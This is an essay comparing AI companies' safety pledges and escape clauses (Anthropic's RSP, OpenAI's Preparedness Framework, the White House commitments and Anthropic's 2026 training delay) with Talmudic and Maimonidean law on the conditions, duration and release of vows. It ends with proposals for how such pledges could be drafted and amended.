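A company that stops work to keep a pledge may fall behind competitors that don't, so drafters have proposed escape clauses. Holden Karnofsky suggested in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a company could say it may no longer follow its commitments if someone who does not follow them is close to building more capable models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of responsible scaling policies, attached duties to such a clause. A company that invoked it could continue scaling, but should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It should also make clear that the danger was immediate, and answer for its decision to go ahead.

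OpenAI attaches four conditions to its right to adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last two conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a careless competitor. METR's clause has no obvious equivalent to them.

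An escape clause requires a company to slow down unless it can point to a rival that justifies going on. Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP reverses that default by requiring Anthropic to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. The appendix sets out three scenarios, two of which involve a "highly capable" model. Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or has probably helped cause the doubling in the pace of AI progress described earlier.

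In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

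"General upleveling" covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The table applies these terms to the cases that could arise.

| Does Anthropic have a highly capable model, or one coming soon? | What it knows about competitors | What it owes |
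|---|---|---|
| No | Anything | No delay, but an effort to match a better safeguard that it could afford |
| Yes | Clear evidence that none is close | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Yes | Strong evidence that all those at or near this level have risk under control | Delay until its protection matches or exceeds theirs |
| Yes | At least one at or near this level does not have risk under control | No delay under the appendix |
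| Yes | Too little to tell | Its "best judgment" |

The fourth case matters most, because a single careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to delay. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, its Risk Report must still compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. This keeps part of METR's demand for openness, though the board and the Trust take the place of state authorities.

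The appendix does not stop Anthropic from pausing when it is not required to, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Vow law similarly lets a speaker waive a condition that serves him. If a man vows that his neighbour will have no benefit from him until the neighbour gives his son some wheat and two barrels of wine, Maimonides lets the man drop the condition without going to a sage, by declaring that it is as if he had received the gifts. A company's condition about its rivals is meant to protect the company, so by the same logic the company could waive it and pause alone.

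### Who decides whether the condition has occurred

The comparison with vows fails when a pledge's condition is hard to measure. The man in the Talmud knows whether he slept, and the man who avoided the house can find out whether the dog is dead. An AI company often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after long study.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards to prevent its AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross. Anthropic also says that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult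 to operationalize". It expects to know even less about competitors, and concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of the scenarios in Appendix A applies.

Anthropic also judges its own case, since a model counts as highly capable under the RSP if Anthropic concludes that it is. The more burdensome that finding would be, the stronger the company's reason to avoid it. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy's requirements for the most advanced models had harmed the company's assessment of risk, and gave this as part of the case for loosening them. It is at least as good an argument for having someone outside the company do the assessment.

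Both companies have taken steps towards outside review. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. But that duty begins only once Anthropic concludes that the model is highly capable, which is the judgment most in need of checking. The Trust can ask for a review without waiting for that conclusion.

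Outside assessors will face inconclusive evidence too, so a pledge needs a rule for cases of doubt. Rav Judah's rule is to behave as if the condition will occur. Anthropic did something similar with its weapons safeguards in 2025, as did OpenAI with Astra. Each acted because it could not rule out the danger. But under Appendix A, Anthropic has to delay only on "clear" or "strong" evidence, so it may continue if it is unsure about its rivals. A drafter can choose either rule, but should write it into the pledge before the test results arrive. Under the strict rule, a company may spend months guarding against a danger that its model does not pose.

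## Time limits and default durations

The rabbis interpreted words for time according to ordinary usage, as they did words for food. Chapter 8 of Mishnah Nedarim covers vows that last a day, a year or until a festival. A small change in wording can greatly change how long such a vow lasts.

Someone who vows in the afternoon not to drink wine "today" may drink at nightfall, when the Jewish day ends. If he vows not to drink wine for "one day", he has to wait until the same hour the next day. Likewise, "this week" ends with the Sabbath, however late in the week he made the vow, while "one week" lasts seven full days.

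The Talmud does not settle how long a vow for "a day" lasts. Because of this doubt, Maimonides rules that a man who vows not to eat for "a day" must wait the full 24 hours, in the chapter of his code that *Time in a Vow* gives in English. But he would not have the man flogged for eating after nightfall.

Maimonides adds that a man who vowed not to eat "today" should, as a precaution, ask a sage before eating after nightfall, even though his vow has ended. Most people don't know the difference between "today" and "one day", so he might otherwise cut a one-day vow short another time. Bertinoro gives the same rule in his notes to *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 8 Mishnah 1*. A company whose pledge has expired on a careful reading could similarly announce the expiry before acting on it, since some of its audience may have understood the pledge to last longer.

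### A year from November 30, 2026

Suppose a company announces on November 30, 2026, that it will keep a certain model off the market "this year". In the Talmud, a vow for "this year" ends at Rosh Hashanah, even if the speaker made it the day before. The rabbis in Sefaria's *22 Rosh Hashana 12b* explain that a single day is enough because the speaker accepted some discomfort and has now felt it. They say the year ends then, rather than in the spring month of Nisan, which begins the year for some other purposes, because vows follow common speech and people ordinarily count years from the autumn.

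By the same reasoning, an American company's pledge for "this year" ends on December 31, a month after the announcement. On the Hebrew calendar, the pledge would last until the following October.

A vow for "one year" runs from the day it is made, but Hebrew years vary in length. Twelve lunar months fall about eleven days short of a solar year, so the calendar adds a thirteenth month in seven years of every nineteen, including the year that began in September 2026. The Mishnah includes the extra month in a vow for "this year". Maimonides includes it in "one year" too, but OU Torah's *Resources and Review Test for Nedarim 63* gives the opposing view of two medieval Spanish authorities, Nissim of Gerona and Solomon ibn Adret, who held that "one year" means twelve months.

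Nissim reasoned that a man who says "one year" has not tied himself to any particular year, so the length of the current year is irrelevant. Ibn Adret took his proof from the biblical law that gives the seller of a house in a walled city a year to buy it back. The rabbis needed a special phrase in the verse to give the seller a thirteenth month in leap years, so a year must otherwise mean twelve months. A later commentator asked how a verse could prove anything about vows, which are interpreted by common speech. He answered that the Bible is brief and may mean more than it states, whereas people who mean an extra month will say so.

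The possible end dates for the company's pledge are as follows.

| Wording | How one reads it | When the pledge ends |
|---|---|---|
| "This year" | Civil calendar | December 31, 2026 |
| "This year" | Hebrew calendar | Sundown on October 1, 2027 |
| "One year" | Hebrew calendar, twelve months | November 20, 2027 |
| "One year" | Civil calendar | November 30, 2027 |
| "One year" | Hebrew calendar with the leap month | December 20, 2027 |

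Most companies will date their pledges by the civil calendar, on which a pledge for "this year" can still end eleven months before a pledge for "one year" made the same day. A company can remove the doubt by writing the end date.

The rabbis set a minimum length for some agreements made for "this year". The year for house rentals begins in Nisan, so a lease for "this year" ends when Nisan arrives, even if it started only a month earlier. At least thirty days must remain, however, because nobody takes the trouble to rent a house for less, according to Sefaria's *12 Rosh Hashana 7b*. A safety pledge is closer to a lease than to a vow of self-denial, because other people make plans around it. A company that promised on December 30 to hold back a model "this year" could keep its promise by waiting two days and still mislead everyone who took it seriously.

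### Four years to deliver

OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling very advanced AI has a four-year term, ending in July 2027, but the team that was supposed to use the computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to the promised fifth.

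OpenAI could in theory still wait until the last few months to deliver all the computing power it promised. The promise set no yearly minimum, so nobody could show in 2024 that the company had missed a deadline. Because OpenAI based the percentage on what it had secured by July 2023, the promise also becomes easier to keep as the company's total computing power grows.

Jewish law has a rule against this kind of postponement. Someone who promises an offering to the Temple must bring it before three pilgrimage festivals have passed, or within about a year. Nissim applied the rule even to vows of abstinence, while Maimonides and the 13th-century scholar Nachmanides limited it to vows to do a good deed. A promise to supply computing power for safety research is more like the promised offering than a vow of abstinence. If OpenAI had named an amount for each year, the team could have pointed to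 a shortfall before it was disbanded.

### Promises that last until something happens

A speaker can also set a vow to end at an event. A vow "until Passover" ends when the festival begins, but one "until it will be Passover" ends when the festival is over, because the phrase could mean "as long as it is Passover". Rabbi Meir held that a vow "until before Passover" ends when the festival begins, while Rabbi Yose held that it ends when the festival is over. Maimonides follows Meir.

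These distinctions apply only to events with a fixed date. A vow that refers to the harvest ends when the harvest begins, whichever phrase the speaker used. The harvest that counts is the one where he made the vow, so a man who vows in a valley and then moves up a mountain still goes by the valley's harvest.

Custom can also shorten a vow. By the usual rule, a man who gives up wine "until it will be Passover" could not drink until the festival ended. Rabbi Judah let him drink on the first night, when Jews drink four cups of wine as a religious duty, because the man presumably did not mean to rule that out.

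The hardest case is a vow "until the rains". Most of the rabbis said it lasts until the second rainfall of the season. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel said it ends on the date when that rain normally comes, even if none falls. Bertinoro, in his notes to *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 8 Mishnah 5*, rules with the majority. For Maimonides, "until the rain", in the singular, means the start of the rainy season, while "until the rains" means the vow ends only once rain actually falls.

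Leading AI companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in 2023 and intended them to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The eight commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, marking AI-generated images and sound, and prioritizing research on bias and privacy.

The text does not name the government whose regulations would end the commitments. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have both come into force at least in part, and a company might argue that one of them ended its commitments. Under the harvest rule, however, the natural reading is federal regulation, because the companies made these commitments at the White House. States have so far led AI regulation in the United States, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for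 AI guardrails in new essay*. SB 53 also concentrates on catastrophic risk, which covers only some of the commitments' eight subjects. On this reading, the commitments are still in effect.

Pledges that last until Congress regulates AI could stay in effect indefinitely if it never acts. A drafter could borrow Simeon's solution and add a date by which regulation should have arrived. If it has not arrived by then, the companies would have to decide publicly whether to continue.

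The list also leaves unclear what date "current" refers to. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's "current most advanced model". If "current" means 2023, these commitments now cover almost every major model. If it means the date of each new release, they cover only models that beat the company's own previous best, and a company could release many weaker models that aren't covered.

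### The nazirite's thirty days

A person who says "I am a nazirite" without naming a term is a nazirite for thirty days. Someone who names a shorter term, such as a day or twenty days, must also serve thirty, because thirty days is the minimum, according to OU Torah's *2,869. The Duration of Nezirus*.

The rabbis derived the number thirty from Numbers 6:5, which requires the nazirite to "be holy" until his days are complete. Hebrew letters double as numerals, and the letters of the word for "he shall be" add up to thirty (10 + 5 + 10 + 5). The Jerusalem Talmud, in Sefaria's translation, also records that Rabbi Jonathan derived 29 by counting the times that "vow", "nazirite" and related words occur in the biblical chapter. His colleagues objected that there are thirty such words, and Rabbi Yose ben Rabbi Abun replied that one of them is needed to define the subject.

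A nazirite shaves his head to end his term. If he named no term, he should shave on the thirty-first day, but he has done his duty if he shaves on the thirtieth. If he said "for thirty days," shaving on the thirtieth does not fulfill his duty. He would have owed thirty days without those words, so the rabbis took them to mean thirty full days.

Adding an hour to a nazirite vow can extend it by a day or by thirty days, depending on the wording. "I am a nazirite for thirty days and one hour" means 31 days, because nobody can be a nazirite for part of a day. "I am a nazirite and one hour" means two terms, because "I am a nazirite" already creates a full term and the extra hour starts another, which cannot be shorter than thirty days.

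Even a person who says "I am a nazirite once, from now until the end of the world" serves thirty days. The Jerusalem Talmud contrasts him with someone who says "from here to such-and-such a place", who remains a nazirite for the length of the journey if it takes more than thirty days. The difference is the word "once", which indicates a single ordinary term. Bertinoro, in *Mishnayos Nazir Perek 1 Mishnah 3*, explains the rest as a complaint that the month will feel as long as the road to the end of the world. Becoming a nazirite for life is possible but requires different wording.

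A stated term can also turn out much longer than the speaker expected. In a story from the Mishnah, translated on Sefaria, Queen Helene vowed to be a nazirite for seven years if her son came home safely from war. He did, and she served the seven years abroad. When she reached the Land of Israel, the school of Hillel told her to serve the seven years again, although the school of Shammai would have required only thirty days. At the end of the second seven years she became ritually impure and had to start over, making 21 years in all. Rabbi Judah put the total at fourteen.

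### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced two delays on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable.

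Anthropic's six-week training delay is a minimum, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). As with Helene's seven years, the time counts only if Anthropic meets other conditions during it. Unlike Helene, who had to follow a ruling by the school of Hillel, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has done enough.

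Amodei dates the delay only by month, November to January, in the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Much of the delay may have passed before anyone outside Anthropic heard of it. One commenter on the post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An announcement with a start date and a list of suspended work would have made that easier to check.

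Amodei set each wait at 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen it. The practice is an experiment with no announced end date, so Anthropic could follow it for years or drop it after one model. Amodei recommends that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors.

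The open-ended part matters more, judging by estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

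If Anthropic kept to the shorter wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the estimated delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for the former and three and a half to five months for the latter. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

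Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the low estimate, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also had benefits that a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure. Amodei said it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

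### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule or pledge on a set date or when a set event occurs, unless someone renews it. Legislators have long used such clauses, and scholars disagree about whether they help.

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can act while they know little and decide again when they know more. AI companies are in much the same position. A time limit may also make agreement easier. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in the US Congress of 2007 to early 2009 were more likely to pass if they had sunset clauses. A company's board might likewise approve a two-year restriction that it would never accept as permanent.

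In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued against temporary laws because each expiry date gives lobbyists and politicians another occasion to trade favours, and a short official term can hide a law's true cost. Each time a company's safety pledge expired, the safety staff would have to argue for it again with the people who want to release the next model.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made fourteen permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In both cases, politics at the time seem to have mattered at least as much as any evidence about how the law had worked.

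Regular reviews have also been hard to sustain. Colorado began setting expiry dates for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states adopted similar laws within a few years. Several later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time.

Another weakness of a sunset clause in a safety pledge is that the company can let the pledge expire by saying nothing. By contrast, a legislature has to debate and vote in public to keep an expiring law, and people who depend on the law will press it to do so. The rabbis' precaution about "today" suggests a remedy. The pledge could stay in force past its end date until the company publicly explains why it is stopping and how it has kept the pledge so far.

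### How long an undated pledge should last

An ordinary vow that names no period does not default to thirty days. In *The Architecture of Vows*, Maimonides lets a speaker set a vow "for thirty days or forever", but he does not say there what happens if the speaker names no period. The answer comes from a discussion in Ketubot, the Talmud's tractate on marriage contracts. A husband who has vowed that his wife may not benefit from him can appoint someone else to support her for thirty days, but must divorce her if the vow is to last longer. Rav says that if the husband named no term, he must divorce her at once. Samuel tells him to wait, because he may find an opening, meaning a fact that would have stopped him from vowing if he had considered it. Both assume that the vow will not expire on its own.

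A nazirite vow can default to thirty days because its terms are standard and known to everyone, it mainly burdens the person who makes it, and he can name a longer term if he wants one. The same default would make no sense for safety pledges, because a company could promise not to release a dangerous model, say nothing about time, and be free to release it a month later.

When a company promises not to do something and gives no end date, the promise should therefore follow the ordinary vow and last until the company publicly withdraws it. Most people would also understand "we will not" that way. Old pledges may then remain in force after the danger has passed, and companies may make fewer pledges for fear of being bound by them indefinitely. But a company can avoid both problems by setting an end date, which its audience cannot do for it.

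An undated promise to supply something, such as money or computing power, needs a different rule, because a company with no deadline can always say it will deliver later. The festival rule suggests a deadline of about a year.

Some pledges will still be doubtful, such as an "experiment" that Anthropic has neither ended nor promised to continue. Maimonides' treatment of "a day" suits them. The company should act on the longer reading, and outsiders should be slower to accuse it of breaking its word if it acted on the shorter one.

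## Who may release a vow, and who may change a pledge

A vow with no end date lasts until someone releases it, and the person who made it cannot do so alone. The rabbis based this rule on the verse that tells a man not to profane his word. In a discussion at Nedarim 81b, included in Sefaria's *Laws of Release from an Oath*, they infer from the verse that even a sage cannot release his own vows. Maimonides finds the permission for release in the same words. He writes that they forbid a man to go back on his oath frivolously, but that a sage may release him if he has come to regret it.

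### How release works

Under Maimonides' laws of oaths, the person bound goes to a sage, or to three ordinary people if there is no sage there. He states what he swore and says that he has changed his mind and would not have sworn had he known how much the oath would trouble him. The sage, or the leading member of the three, asks whether he has already changed his mind and, when he says yes, replies, "It is permitted for you."

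The sage may speak any language, but he must use a word that means release or forgiveness. If he says instead that he annuls the oath, his words have no effect, because only a father or husband can annul.

Nobody may send an agent to ask for release from a vow, except that a husband may convey his wife's regret to three people who have already gathered. He may not assemble them for the purpose. The Talmud learns this from Ravina, who took his wife's case to Rav Ashi. Because Ravina did this even though he was a distinguished sage himself, the rabbis also concluded that a sage may not release vows where his own teacher lives. Maimonides allows it with the teacher's consent. He also bars anyone from releasing vows where someone more learned is available.

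The rabbis had to reconcile two biblical phrases to decide who could release a vow. Rav Aha bar Jacob allowed three lay people to do so by linking the passage on vows to one about sacrifices, which is addressed to "Aaron and his sons and all of Israel". But Moses gave the laws of vows to "the heads of the tribes", which suggests that only leaders may release them. In Sefaria's translation, the answer is that this phrase refers to a single expert, who can release a vow alone.

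The rabbis disagreed about how formal the release of a vow should be. They learned from Rabban Gamliel's conduct that a sage must sit to release a vow, and that nobody may give a legal ruling while drunk. Maimonides, however, lets the sage stand. He also permits release at night, and on the Sabbath if the person who vowed needs it for that day, because release is not a judgment. For the same reason, that person's relatives may release him, although they could not judge his lawsuit.

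A conflict-of-interest rule still applies. If a sage refuses to release a vow that forbids a woman to her husband, he may not marry her himself, because the refusal might have served his own interest. The Talmud infers that if he did release her, and her husband later died or divorced her, the sage could marry her.

### When the vow concerns someone else

If Reuben makes Simon swear an oath and Simon accepts it, a sage can release Simon only in Reuben's presence. If Reuben vows to take no benefit from Simon, Simon must also be there when a sage releases Reuben. Maimonides applies this even if Simon is a child or is not Jewish. He explains that Simon needs to know Reuben has been released, so that the two can deal with each other again.

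Rav Nahman derived the rule from Exodus, where God tells Moses "in Midian" to return to Egypt. The rabbis took the place name as a hint that Moses had sworn to his father-in-law in Midian and had to go there to be released. They found a second proof in the story of Zedekiah, the last king of Judah, whom the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar had made swear by God. In Sefaria's text of Nedarim 65a, Zedekiah caught Nebuchadnezzar eating a live hare and swore not to tell anyone. The Sanhedrin, the high court in Jerusalem, later released him without Nebuchadnezzar there, and Zedekiah revealed what he had seen.

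The story ends with the judges sitting on the ground in silence, described in words from Lamentations, the biblical book that mourns Jerusalem's destruction. My Jewish Learning's *Nedarim 65* (2022) reads this as suggesting that the improper release may have led Nebuchadnezzar to destroy the Temple.

*Nedarim 65a-b* (2015) sets out the Jerusalem Talmud's two reasons for requiring the other person's presence. One is suspicion, because someone who sees the vow ignored and does not know of the release will think the speaker broke it. The other is embarrassment, because having to face the other person makes people more careful about what they vow. Informing the other person afterwards would be enough to prevent suspicion, commentators point out, but the embarrassment depends on a meeting.

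On neither reason does the other person get a veto. A child's presence is enough, and a child has no legal power to consent.

### Release after a breach

Release undoes an oath as though the person had never sworn, so it can also cancel the penalty for breaking the oath. Maimonides gives the case of a man who swears not to eat a loaf and then eats it. He must bring a sacrifice if he forgot the oath, and he is liable to a flogging if he broke it deliberately. But if he regrets having sworn, and a sage releases him before he brings the sacrifice or the flogging begins, he is exempt from both, even if the court has already tied him up.

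The rabbis of the Talmud were stricter about release. OU Torah's *Shevuos* explains that Rava let the man seek release only while a piece of the loaf at least as big as an olive was left, since otherwise the oath had nothing to apply to. Ameimar allowed release even after the man had finished the loaf, because he had yet to be punished. However, Hadran's *Shevuot 28* shows that Ameimar did not allow it once the court had tied the man to the stake. He relied on Samuel's ruling that a man who escapes at that point faces no further punishment, presumably because the tying counts as his punishment.

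Because a release is retroactive, someone who has sworn the same thing several times needs a separate release from each oath. If a man swears three times not to eat a loaf, only the first oath takes effect, because the loaf is already forbidden when he swears the others. But if a sage releases the first oath, the second takes its place, and the man still may not eat the loaf.

Companies also repeat their promises. A company might promise the same safety test in its framework, a joint declaration and a blog post. If it then rewrites only the framework, the other two promises still stand, and their readers are entitled to expect the test.

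Retroactive release would be a poor rule for pledges. The sacrifice and the flogging punish an offence against God, so cancelling them need not harm anyone else. But a company that skips a promised test may already have exposed other people to danger, and it can't undo that by amending its policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the RSP extended the interval to six months, but Anthropic still listed the delay among the cases where it had fallen short of the old version. Anthropic was right to do this, and a drafter could make the practice a rule by stating that amendments never excuse earlier breaches.

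### Has release become too easy?

Where there is no sage, three acquaintances can release a person from a vow he regrets, and they may be his cousins. Sefaria's *Laws of Optional Restrictions* also describes a yearly custom of reciting a text before three people in the days leading up to Rosh Hashanah or Yom Kippur, in a version that covers all past and future vows. In the usual wording, participants say they have made too many vows to list, so the three never hear what was vowed and cannot question them about it.

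Rava's worry about teaching people to disclaim vows in advance applies equally to a ceremony that offers release every autumn. The presence rule limits the harm, since the ceremony should not release anyone from a vow about someone absent.

However, Rabinowitz, in the Jewish Virtual Library article, attributes the whole release procedure to the rabbis' view that people should not vow at all. If vows are usually a mistake, easy release does more good than harm. People who care about AI safety mostly want companies to make pledges and keep them, so they have less reason to welcome easy release.

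### How Anthropic changes its policy

Under the current RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog.

The Trust is the part of this arrangement that most resembles an outside sage. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no shares in the company. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings of the Trust a formal requirement. Those briefings cover model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses, so the trustees should know a good deal about the practical effects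 of a policy change.

The Trust's authority varies with the subject.

| Subject | The Trust's role |
|---|---|
| Membership of the board | Elects a majority of directors and can remove them |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Can require one, and must approve the reviewer |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve it, as must the board |
| Any other Risk Report | Hears of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it |
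| A change to the RSP | Is consulted |

The last row weakens the others. For example, the Trust can block a Risk Report that excuses Anthropic's risks by pointing to its rivals, but the board could remove that power from the RSP after only consulting the Trust. The trustees could respond by replacing directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, confirms that they generally have this authority. But replacing directors is a drastic way to object to one amendment, and the amendment might already be in force by then.

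### Would a sage accept this?

Anthropic's procedure comes close to self-release. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October, before the planned listing. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela held two, investors had filled one, and the Trust had filled three and left a fourth vacant. The chief executive breaks ties, so with six directors voting, he needed only two others to pass a change he had proposed himself.

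Vow law would not disqualify the sister, since relatives may release a vow. It would disqualify the brother if he counts as the speaker. One could argue that he doesn't, because the company made the pledge and its chief executive is a different person. But the board acts for the company, so on that view no director is fully separate from the speaker, including those the Trust elected. Only the trustees are fully separate, and they don't have a vote on the change.

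The trustees' competence is harder to assess. Anthropic says in its filing that it intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its newest member in July was Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. He has seen what happens when institutions underestimate a risk. That experience is useful for questioning a company that wants to loosen its rules, but it helps less with the technical details.

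Those details can matter a great deal. In May 2025, the month it first adopted stronger safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote about the security standard for its more dangerous models. The footnote had excused Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger from these models was that many people would misuse them, and that a few employees capable of stealing one would not much affect that danger. This may well be correct, but someone without a background in security could hardly tell.

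Maimonides lets lay people release a vow only where there is no sage, and experts on AI security do exist. Anthropic already has rules for choosing outside experts to review its Risk Reports. They must have relevant experience and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not be related to or live with anyone at the company. These rules are stricter than vow law, and they should be, because loosening a safety pledge affects third parties and is closer to judging a case than to releasing someone from a vow about wine. Anthropic could let the Trust call in the same experts before a policy change.

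The people the pledge protects have no guaranteed role in the procedure. Publishing a change on the day it takes effect would address the concern about suspicion, since anyone who later sees Anthropic act differently can look up the change. But the concern about embarrassment would remain, because the company never has to face anyone before it acts. The public can't attend a board meeting, but Anthropic could publish a draft of the change a few weeks early, with the Trust's opinion of it.

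Sometimes the people affected by a changed pledge are the company's own staff. Until July 2026, Anthropic's RSP entitled all staff with regular clearance to read unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, on the grounds that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The rest still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic could easily have asked its staff before the change, but the RSP does not require it to.

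OpenAI's procedure gives outsiders less formal influence. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The board can reverse the decision, but OpenAI doesn't have to consult any body like the Trust. But OpenAI gave early notice of its August 2026 rewrite, so critics could object before the old promises were gone.

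Vow law also treats making a commitment differently from undoing one. A man can forbid himself wine without asking anybody, but he needs a sage to release him before he can drink it again. Anthropic uses the same procedure to tighten its RSP as to loosen it. It has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. The changes include new powers for the Trust, clarifications and looser terms. A drafter could let management tighten a pledge on its own but require the Trust's consent to loosen it. Companies would then be tempted to describe a loosening as a clarification, so the Trust should also decide which changes need its consent.

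## Grounds for release, and Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause pledge

A sage may release someone from a vow only if they regret having made it. If they do not already regret it, the sage looks for an opening (*petach*), a fact that would have stopped them from vowing if they had considered it.

Either way, the person must regret having made the vow at all, because release undoes a vow from the start. Regretting it only from now on is never enough, according to *ARE WE ARE POSE'ACH WITH COMMON NOLAD?*, a digest of rulings on the Talmud study site dafyomi.co.il. Suppose a woman vowed to give up wine for a year. If after six months she is glad she abstained but would now like a drink, she has no grounds for release yet. A change of mood can be grounds, however. Abraham ben David, a 12th-century critic of Maimonides, would release anyone who vowed in anger or sadness and regrets the vow now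 that the feeling has passed.

### Finding an opening

Maimonides has judges look for an opening to release a man from his oath, even when he wants to keep it, if keeping it would lead to sin or strife. If he has sworn to divorce his wife, they tell him that people will gossip about his children, and that if she marries someone else he can never remarry her. If he has sworn off meat and wine for thirty days, they point out that a festival will fall in that time. They release him if he answers that he would not have sworn had he known. If he says he still wants the oath, he has to keep it.

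The rabbis disagreed about what a sage may ask a man who wants release from a vow. At Nedarim 64a, in Sefaria's translation, Rabbi Eliezer lets the sage ask whether the man would have vowed had he known that his carelessness about vows would shame his parents. Most rabbis forbid the question. Rabbi Tzadok, who agrees with them, says that a sage might as well ask whether the man would have vowed had he known that it would lessen the honour of God, and in that case "there are no vows." Abaye explains that the man might claim regret he doesn't feel, because nobody would dare to say that he would have vowed anyway. The majority does allow Rabbi Eliezer's question when the vow concerns the man's parents.

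### The town scribe and Rabbi Akiva

A new development (*nolad*) is something that arises after someone makes a vow. In *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 9 Mishnah 2*, a man vows to take no benefit from someone who then becomes the town scribe, whom Bertinoro describes as a scholar everyone needs. Another vows not to enter a house that later becomes a synagogue. Each says he would not have vowed had he known this would happen. Rabbi Eliezer lets a sage use such developments as openings for releasing the vow, but the Sages do not.

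According to Bertinoro, the Sages reasoned that even if the man had thought of the possibility, he would have dismissed it as something that would never happen and vowed anyway. The law follows the Sages.

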